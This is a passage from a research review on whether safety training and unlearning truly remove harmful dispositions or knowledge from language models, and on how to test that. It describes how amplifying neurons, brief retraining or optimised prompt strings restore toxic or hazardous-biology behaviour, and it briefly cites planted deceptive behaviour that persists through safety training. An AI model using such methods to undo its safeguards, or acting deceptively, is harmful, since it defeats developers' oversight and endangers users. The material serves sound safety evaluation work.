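Models also seem to recognise harmful content well past the start of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers partway through with the marker that normally starts the model's turn, and read the activations at that point. The longer the answer, the more clearly these activations showed whether it was harmful. A model that has stopped refusing may still have much of what it needs to refuse. But if it learned to recognise harm in pretraining, a model without any safety training would be able to recognise it too.

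### Toxic language after safety training

Safety training may also cover older tendencies without removing them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this in GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

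They looked for the cause in individual neurons. Each neuron has input weights k and output weights v. When the activations x reach it, it adds

f(k·x) v

to them, so k determines when the neuron is active and v determines what it contributes. In some neurons, v makes insults and swear words more likely. DPO hardly changed these neurons' weights, but small changes throughout the earlier layers shifted x so that the neurons became less active.

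Lee and colleagues then multiplied the input weights of seven such neurons by ten, and toxicity rose to 0.458. Scaling weights by a constant can't teach a model insults, so the model must have kept the capability to produce toxic language. They conclude that DPO had bypassed that capability rather than removed it.

It's less clear that they had undone what DPO did. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested four models, including GPT-2 medium. In the pre-DPO version of each model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. In GPT-2, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465 (on a different scale from Lee and colleagues'), whereas DPO lowered it to 0.210. These neurons therefore account for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, and for as little as 2.5 percent in the other models.

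DPO had instead changed the activity of neurons throughout each model. Slightly more than half of them pushed less towards toxic language than before, and the others pushed more. Setting only the first group to its post-DPO activity reproduced at least 85 percent of DPO's effect in every model. That figure is high partly because Yang and colleagues left out the second group, which offsets some of the effect.

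Amplifying seven neurons therefore probably made GPT-2 toxic again through a different mechanism, without reversing most of DPO's changes. It might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic, in which case the close match between 0.458 and 0.453 would be a coincidence. The experiment is good evidence that the capability survived, but weaker evidence that DPO only covered the old disposition.

### Drift back towards earlier behaviour

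Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, a property they call elasticity. Their theory compares a model to springs in series, with one spring for each dataset. In this theory, further training changes the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If there were 100,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the model's fit to the safety data would change 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

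However, the theorem treats the model as if it had trained on the old and new data together, while fine-tuning usually uses only the new data. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation.

One experiment used three successive versions of a model saved during fine-tuning. Earlier versions were trained on the outputs of later ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the error was lower when a later version was trained on an earlier one's outputs, though the gap ranged from almost nothing to about 0.1. This suggests that going back is easier, but the two directions used different text, and the earlier versions' outputs may simply have been easier to predict.

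In another experiment, models were first trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen a larger number of positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but once trained on negative reviews they changed faster and ended up more negative than the others. The same happened with safe and unsafe answers. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

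This could be a return to pretraining behaviour, but a model also learns a lot about film reviews from 10,000 positive ones, which might help it learn to write negative ones. The second stage also trained the models directly towards the opposite behaviour, so training on unrelated data would better test whether they revert on their own.

If a behaviour persists without any retraining, that is stronger evidence that the disposition survived fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that deceptive behaviour persisted in language models through safety training. They knew the behaviour was there before the safety training because they had planted it themselves. Other kinds of training may still remove a behaviour that persists in this way. Later that year, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that adversarial training on a model's internal activations made models more robust to persistent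 harmful behaviours.

### From narrow training to broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a small amount of benign data could reverse this, even when the data was unrelated to alignment.

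They traced the misalignment to features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. The most influential feature represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening such features increased misalignment, and weakening them reduced it. They could sometimes use the toxic-persona feature to detect that a training procedure would cause misalignment before it showed in the model's sampled answers.

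These features seem to come from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced them in four open models to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting a single feature almost restored misaligned models to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly concludes that narrow training draws on something the model already has.

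A model can therefore have most of what it needs for a disposition it has never shown. If a model quickly becomes misaligned again after benign training, this may be because any pretrained model can become misaligned quickly.

### Does earlier training leave a trace?

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked for a trace of the earlier training itself. They used pretrained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 2 to 8 billion weights, after brief training in following instructions. The experiment had three stages:

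1. They trained a model towards a disposition, such as giving safe answers, for up to 1,024 steps.
2. They trained it in the opposite direction until its score returned to the starting level.
3. They trained it towards the first disposition again.

The longer the first stage of training had lasted, the faster the model changed in the third. This held for safe answers, for positive and negative film reviews, and for emergent misalignment. A few steps of benign training largely removed the misalignment, but a few steps of misaligned training brought it back.

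Huang and colleagues started the third stage from matched scores, which avoided the head start that complicated Zhou's relearning experiment. But they matched only one overall score, to within 0.5 percentage points for safety and 3 points for misalignment. Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in which requests they refuse and how they phrase their refusals.

They also measured the probability each model assigned to the text from the first stage after its behaviour had returned to normal. The table gives the log-probability per token for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. Values closer to zero mean higher probability.

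| Text from the first stage | Model before any of the stages | 128 steps, then reversed | 1,024 steps, then reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.863 |
| Negative film reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.902 |
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.044 |
| Misaligned answers | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.143 |

The log-probability of the misaligned text never returned to its original value. After 1,024 steps of misaligned training and the reversal, each token was still about 20 percent more likely than under the original model.

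However, the original model hadn't gone through the reversal either. Training on negative reviews makes all film reviews more likely, including positive ones, and training on good advice may also make bad advice more likely. The difference between 128 and 1,024 steps is better evidence, although the longer training may also have needed a longer reversal. This difference was about 0.10 for safe answers and appeared in all three runs, but it was only 0.02 for misaligned answers and went the other way in one run. The evidence for a lasting trace is therefore fairly good for safety training and weak for emergent misalignment.

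### A theory of alignment dynamics

Huang and colleagues explain these results with a theory of how fine-tuning changes S, the probability that a model's answer shows the chosen disposition. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token, and learning one token doesn't affect the others. Then a small training step of size η changes S by

ΔS = η S(1 − S) × [(a − b)·p − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²]

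If the disposition is refusing, the terms work as follows:

- a gives the probability of each possible answer when the model refuses, and b does the same when it doesn't.
- p gives the share of each answer in the training data.
- (a − b)·p is the "driving force". It is positive if the data look more like the model's refusals than like its other answers.
- The remaining two terms are the "rebound force". Σaᵢ² is 1 if the model always refuses in the same way, and 0.1 if it uses ten refusals equally often.

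Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over ten possibilities. It then trains on unrelated data, with a driving force close to zero. If it has only one way of refusing, the bracket is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it has ten, the bracket is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, so refusals decline about eleven times more slowly.

Huang and colleagues trained models to refuse with one fixed sentence, ten fixed sentences, ordinary varied answers, or answers rewritten in ten styles. The less varied the refusals, the faster later training removed them, even when the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. They therefore recommend using varied data for safety training.

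Despite its name, the rebound force is not evidence that an older disposition survives beneath fine-tuning, because nothing in the simple formula refers to the model's pretrained state. The force only lowers the probability of the answers the model currently gives. By itself, it moves S towards the point where S Σaᵢ² equals (1 − S) Σbᵢ². If both kinds of answer are equally varied, that point is 0.5, whatever the pretrained model did.

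The theory can also explain faster relearning. Suppose two models refuse 20 percent of the time, and their other answers are again spread over ten possibilities. One has never had refusal training and uses five refusals equally often. The other was trained to refuse and then had that training reversed, but it still uses the sentence it was trained on in 90 percent of its refusals. If both now train on that sentence, the bracket is 0.24 for the first model and about 0.82 for the second, so the second starts to change more than three times as fast.

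In this example, the wording of the refusals has survived, but the tendency to refuse is no stronger than in the model that never had the training. In the experiments, the first and third stages used answers from the same source, so the models may also have relearned faster because they remembered the wording. Using refusals in a new style for the third stage would test this, much as Yoon and colleagues separated the form of a text from its topic in unlearning.

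The full theory covers whole answers and allows for the possibility that learning one token affects others. It assumes that supervised fine-tuning takes small steps on limited data, and that training on one example affects the others in roughly the same way throughout. Huang and colleagues haven't extended the whole theory to reinforcement learning or DPO, and they say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale. They also couldn't measure the two forces in large models, so their experiments test only the theory's general predictions.

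### A model that never had the disposition

To use a disposition's quick return as evidence that training never removed it, we need to compare the model with one that never had the disposition and receives the same retraining. People often argue from the quick return alone.

Jain and colleagues' story-writing models provide one of the few such comparisons. The models that had once written plot twists relearned to do so faster than the control learned, which is some evidence that fine-tuning left a trace. But the control also learned quickly, so much of the apparent recovery could have been new learning.

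For refusals, a suitable control would be the pretrained Llama 2, trained to follow instructions but never to refuse. If the same ten examples also took this model from almost no refusals to 99 percent, we could learn nothing from the chat model's recovery about what had survived. If the control reached only 30 percent, the chat model must have kept something useful, though possibly only the wording of its refusals. Researchers should also test both models after one, two and five examples, because a difference between them might disappear by the tenth.

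For safety, how easily a harmful disposition appears may matter more than whether it survived fine-tuning. Better removal could reduce the risk if a few examples produce the disposition much faster in a model that once had it than in one that never did. If they produce it just as quickly in both, more thorough removal won't help much, and developers would have to make models harder to retrain or restrict who can retrain them.

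A more informative test would use details of a disposition that a few examples can't teach. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a chat model refused 120 of 200 borderline requests, in a pattern that other models don't share. Retraining it to refuse ten clearly harmful requests would give it almost no information about that pattern. If it then refused mostly the same 120 requests again, and a control retrained the same way refused a different set, much of the original disposition must have survived. If both refused nearly all 200, the retraining probably taught them a cruder rule.

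## How can one test whether training has removed something?

When developers claim that training has removed some knowledge, they may mean that the model no longer answers questions about it, that restoring it would take a lot of work, or that the model would regain it no more easily than one that never had it. Researchers should decide which of these they are testing, because a model can stop answering and still recover almost everything after a few training steps. The claim also needs to be more specific than "the knowledge is gone". For example, it could be that after 200 training steps on facts about some of the people the model was trained to forget, it does no better on questions about the others than a model that never read about any of them.

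### Choosing the data and the control

The relearning data should reveal as little as possible about the held-out items. This is easy with random facts, but benchmark questions often come in groups. Ten questions about one invented author may reveal each other's answers, so all ten belong on the same side of the split. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the TOFU benchmark this way in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. They retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. The wording should differ too, as it did in Zhou's experiment, so that a model can't score well just by repeating a sentence it has recently seen.

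The best control is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set, but researchers rarely have one outside benchmarks such as TOFU. They can instead teach invented facts to some copies of a model and use a copy that never learned them as the control, though facts from pretraining may be harder to remove than facts learned this way. The control should also have had as much related training as the model being tested. Zhou stopped training the models with different histories at the same point, once each had learned what it was meant to learn.

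Unlearning may itself change how quickly a model learns. Researchers can check this by putting a second control through the same unlearning.

### The recovered share

Let O be the original model's score on the held-out items, T the treated model's score after relearning, and C the control's score after the same relearning. Then

recovered share = (T − C) / (O − C)

In a hypothetical example where the original model scores 80 percent, the treated model 65 and the control 30, the recovered share is (65 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 70 percent. Subtracting the control's score removes the part of each score that comes from the relearning data, general knowledge and lucky guesses.

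Without a control, a researcher might simply divide 65 by 80 and report that 81 percent of the knowledge had survived. That figure would be the same no matter how well the control did:

| Original (invented figures) | Treated, after relearning | Control, after relearning | Without the control | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65 | 30 | 81% | 70% |
| 80 | 65 | 62 | 81% | 17% |

In the bottom row, a model that never learned the material does almost as well as the treated one, so the treated model's 65 percent is very little evidence that it retained the material.

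Relearning may also teach the format of the test, which would help the original model too. Deeb and Roger therefore gave their original model the same retraining. In the top row, if this retraining raised the original model's score from 80 to 85, the recovered share would fall to 64 percent.

The formula becomes unreliable when the original model and the control have similar scores. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the recovered share in the top row has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With scores of 80, 77 and 70, the share would again be 70 percent, but its standard error would be about 25 percentage points. A good test therefore uses questions that the control can't answer.

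The share is negative if the treated model does worse than the control. This is more likely to mean that unlearning damaged the treated model's ability to learn than that the removal was unusually thorough.

### When the test teaches the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some tests add to a model the knowledge they are meant to detect. Phi-1.5, a small model, was released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known anything about the authors described in TOFU. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about those authors, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly.

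Part of the rise may have come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. But practice with the format can't raise accuracy above chance on facts the model has never seen, so anything higher must come from clues in the questions, such as a name that suggests a nationality. Either way, a researcher who ran this test on an unlearned model without a control could mistake the rise for recovered memory.

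A control matters less when the treated model recovers almost completely. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology. RMU had lowered a model's accuracy from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, and training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4 percent. The recovered share would be 95 percent if a control had scored 25 percent after the same training, and 92 percent if it had scored 40 percent.

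Prompts can carry information as well. Łucki and colleagues also searched for a string of 100 tokens that would make an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before any question. With it, accuracy reached nearly 55 percent on almost 1,300 four-option questions. Feng and colleagues compare the information in the answers with the most the string could hold:

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits in the answers

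100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits in the string

The string could have contained the answers, but it probably didn't. The search used fewer than ten questions, so there was little opportunity to encode the answers to the rest.

A second experiment has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues trained a model until it had memorised the test, then used seven of the questions to find a string that worked well on that model. Putting the string before the questions raised the accuracy of the original model, which hadn't memorised the test, from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. Seven questions are unlikely to have supplied about 180 extra correct answers. The string more likely helps with this kind of question in general, but that is still a good reason to give the control the same prompt.

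Feng and colleagues recommend setting an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add. Nobody can measure this precisely yet, but even a rough count would distinguish the five examples above from a test that retrains a model on the whole forget set.

### When the test finds too little

A test can also miss surviving knowledge if retraining stops too early. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with lists of names, the forgotten pair rarely returned after seven retraining steps but often did after seventeen. Retraining for too long can hide surviving knowledge too, because the control catches up. Zhou followed the models for 64 updates, but a single test after the last update would have missed the advantage from earlier learning.

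If a model hasn't recovered by the end of the test, the result is only a lower limit on the number of steps recovery takes. Song and colleagues counted the steps until the average probability of the right answers on held-out items reached half of its original value. A model that hasn't reached that point after 100 steps, for example, might need only 110.

The learning rate matters for similar reasons. If it is too low, the knowledge seems permanently lost from every model, and if it is too high, training may wreck the model. A real attacker would use whatever rate works best, so researchers should try several and, as with prompts, choose the best on one set of items and test it on another.

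A relearning test can also miss knowledge if its data are in the wrong format. Feng and colleagues took one model trained to forget hazardous biology using multiple-choice questions and another trained to forget it using ordinary text, then retrained copies of each on both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. Testers who don't know how a developer removed the material should therefore try more than one format.

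The result can also depend on how answers are scored. One can score a multiple-choice question by which answer letter the model gives the highest probability, or by which answer text has the highest probability per token. Feng and colleagues found that retraining restored unlearned models to about their original accuracy when they were scored by letter, but often not when they were scored by text. This was particularly true after negative preference optimization (NPO), which uses the answers to be forgotten as examples of what not to produce. Similarly, a model given an optimised string scored 53.9 percent by letter but 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer out.

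If the treated model clearly beats the control in any test format, it has kept some knowledge, even if some researchers regard the results as inconclusive because other formats show no difference. Similarly, people can often recognise a word that they can't recall, which shows that they haven't completely forgotten it. The format matters more for practical risk, since an attacker usually needs written instructions rather than the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

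Before trusting a test that finds no hidden knowledge, researchers should run it on a model known to contain some, as Deeb and Roger did. If the test misses it there, finding nothing in another model is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### When retention and relearning disagree

Researchers also have to choose whether to measure what a model still knows (retention) or how quickly it relearns. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared the two measures in small networks that learned to tell handwritten 1s from 2s, then 3s from 4s, then 1s from 2s again. Each stage ended when the network had kept a running accuracy of 90 percent for five steps. They tried four optimizers, the rules for turning gradients into weight changes. The savings in the table are calculated from the average length of each stage.

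| Optimizer (Ashley and colleagues) | Steps to learn 1s and 2s | Steps to relearn them | Savings | Rank by retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | 60 | 49 | 18% | 1 |
| Plain gradient descent | 106 | 52 | 51% | 2 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 136 | 155 | −14% | 3 (tied) |
| Adam | 83 | 136 | −64% | 3 (tied) |

RMSProp retained by far the most, but plain gradient descent had the largest savings, mainly because it was slow to learn the digits the first time. RMSProp relearned them in about as few steps but had less room to improve.

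Which measure is better depends on the question. An attacker cares about the number of steps, and the top two are practically equal by that measure. Savings is more informative about memory, though it still needs a control.

In a harder version with pictures of clothes, retention fell below 0.1 percent with all four optimizers, so retention couldn't rank them, but relearning could. Plain gradient descent took 30 percent longer than it had the first time, and Adam took about 2.6 times as long. Ashley (2020), in *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks*, had already chosen both measures for a set of tests, partly because they "tell different stories". Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting at least these two measures.

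### How many runs?

Training the same network with a different random seed gives a different result, so it takes many runs to detect small differences. Ashley and colleagues used 50 seeds to choose the learning rates and another 500 for the results. Even so, the difference between 49 and 52 steps is within the noise.

Runs with language models need much more compute, so researchers usually do only a few. Zhou repeated the main comparison with three seeds when adding the wrong-answer history, and the advantage from earlier learning was 0.239, 0.189 and 0.081 nats. The average of 0.170 was close to the first result, but any one of these runs alone could have been misleading about the size of the advantage. A 95 percent confidence interval based on these three numbers alone runs from about −0.03 to 0.37 nats.

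Three seeds may be enough if the treated model outscores the control by 35 points, but researchers need many more to show that the two are equivalent. They should vary both the unlearning seed and the choice of items to relearn, since relearning some items may restore the rest better than relearning others.

### Forecasting recovery from inside the model

Relearning tests take time, and developers may want to check hundreds of versions of a model. Song and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict recovery without retraining. They asked an unlearned model questions about a forgotten author without giving the author's name, and kept only the questions where the model didn't produce the name. They then took activations from the model's middle and later layers, estimated how the remaining layers would transform them, and checked whether part of the name was among the ten highest-scoring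 tokens.

The J-Access score has the same form as the recovered share. It is 0 if the name appears as often as in a model trained without the forgotten authors, and 1 if it appears as often as in the original model. Across 398 public unlearned models, the median score was 0.69.

They then retrained a selection of these models. Models with higher scores tended to recover in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect ordering). The score was more weakly correlated, at 0.35, with how many more held-out answers returned than in the control. Among models that had passed a standard unlearning test, this second correlation was only 0.18, so the forecast was least useful for the models a developer would most want to check.

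The score couldn't predict which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 50.4 percent of the time, which is about chance. A low score therefore can't show that a particular person's data is gone. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly blocks a route shared by all the facts, that relearning a few of them reopens it, and that which others return then depends on the details of the retraining.

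When Song and colleagues penalised the score more heavily during unlearning, it fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten answers that returned after retraining rose from 28 to 39 percent. The penalty had apparently made the knowledge harder to measure without removing it. Developers should therefore keep at least one test out of training.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure in bits how much knowledge survives unlearning. They train one probe on the original model's activations and another on the unlearned model's to predict whether a question belongs to the forget set. They require the two probes to agree, and call the information they share "residual knowledge". The information available only in the original model is "unlearned knowledge". Since the probes answer a yes-or-no question, residual and unlearned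 knowledge together can't exceed 1 bit.

In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge about TOFU's forgotten authors, and RMU left 0.08. A model retrained without those authors had 0.002, which suggests the probes weren't just picking up differences between the two sets of questions. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of attacks on the unlearned models at 0.45 to 0.71, while a standard test of whether a text was in the training data correlated at 0.24 to 0.51.

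There are several reasons for caution:

- The probes detect whether a question belongs to the forget set. A model might recognise this without knowing the answer.
- The method gives a lower limit, so a high value is a warning but a low one doesn't clear the model.
- Residual and unlearned knowledge should add up to the same total for every unlearning method, because the original model is the same. For the Llama model, the total ranges from 0.63 bits with gradient ascent to 0.89 with RMU, so the estimates are rough.

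The two audits also differ on RMU. It left the least residual knowledge of the five methods that Goel and colleagues tested, but its median J-Access was 0.88, among the highest of the eight that Song and colleagues tested. The settings probably matter a great deal, because one RMU model recovered none of the answers when Song and colleagues retrained it, while another recovered about 70 percent. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another unlearned with the same method, so researchers have to test each model.

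### Testing a model that keeps changing

Forgotten facts may also return when nobody is trying to restore them. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied this in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links, such as one between a person and an employer. Their models represent each person, place or company as a list of numbers and use these lists to rank possible facts by likelihood. After the models unlearned some facts, training continued on other true facts, as it would in ordinary use.

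Facts in a graph help predict one another, so even a model retrained without the forgotten facts recovers some of them. Fazel and colleagues therefore give this control the same update and subtract its improvement. In the notation used above, with subscripts for before and after the update,

leakage = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before)

Before the update, one unlearned model ranked the forgotten facts nearly as low as the control did. After the update, the unlearned model had regained about as much as unlearning had removed, beyond what the control regained. A test on the day of release would have missed this recovery.

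Leakage should be read alongside the score before the update. Suppose unlearning did nothing, so the treated model scores 80 before and after the update, while the control rises from 20 to 30. The leakage is −10, which looks excellent even though the model forgot nothing. Adding the 60-point gap between the models before the update gives 50, the numerator of the recovered share.

### What each result supports

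| Result | Conclusion | Where it may be good enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails ordinary questions, but clearly beats the control after a little relearning or with a different prompt | Suppressed | A hosted service where users can't retrain the model and the developer screens for such prompts |
| The model doesn't recover within the tested budget | Costly to restore within this budget | Attackers who have less data, computing power or skill than the testers |
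| The model stays within a small, preset margin of the control at every budget and in every format tested | Indistinguishable from never learned, by these tests | Requests to delete personal data, and models with public weights |

Suppression may be enough to stop a chatbot from repeating someone's address in ordinary use, but not if the developer plans to keep fine-tuning the model or lets customers do so, because fine-tuning may unintentionally restore the address.

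Testers who make a claim about how hard it is to restore knowledge should state the limits of their test, including the number of examples and training steps, the range of learning rates and what they knew about the unlearning method. They should also report how much training a control model that never had the knowledge needs to learn it. If the control can learn it in 300 steps, raising the number needed to restore it in the unlearned model from 300 to 3,000 achieves little, since an attacker could train the control instead.

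To claim that a model is indistinguishable from one that never learned the material, researchers need evidence that any difference is negligible, not just a test that finds no difference. Suppose they decide in advance that a gap of up to 5 points is negligible, and they measure a gap of 2. A 95 percent confidence interval from −8 to 12 would make the test inconclusive, while one from 0 to 4 would support the claim because it lies entirely within the margin. They can set a realistic margin by first comparing controls trained with different seeds. This comparison would have kept Zhou from setting a target that even models with the same history couldn't meet.

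A person who requests deletion is asking for a model that never used their data, so the natural standard is to match a control trained without it. That may not be enough for dangerous knowledge, because the control itself might learn to give dangerous instructions after an hour of training on public documents.
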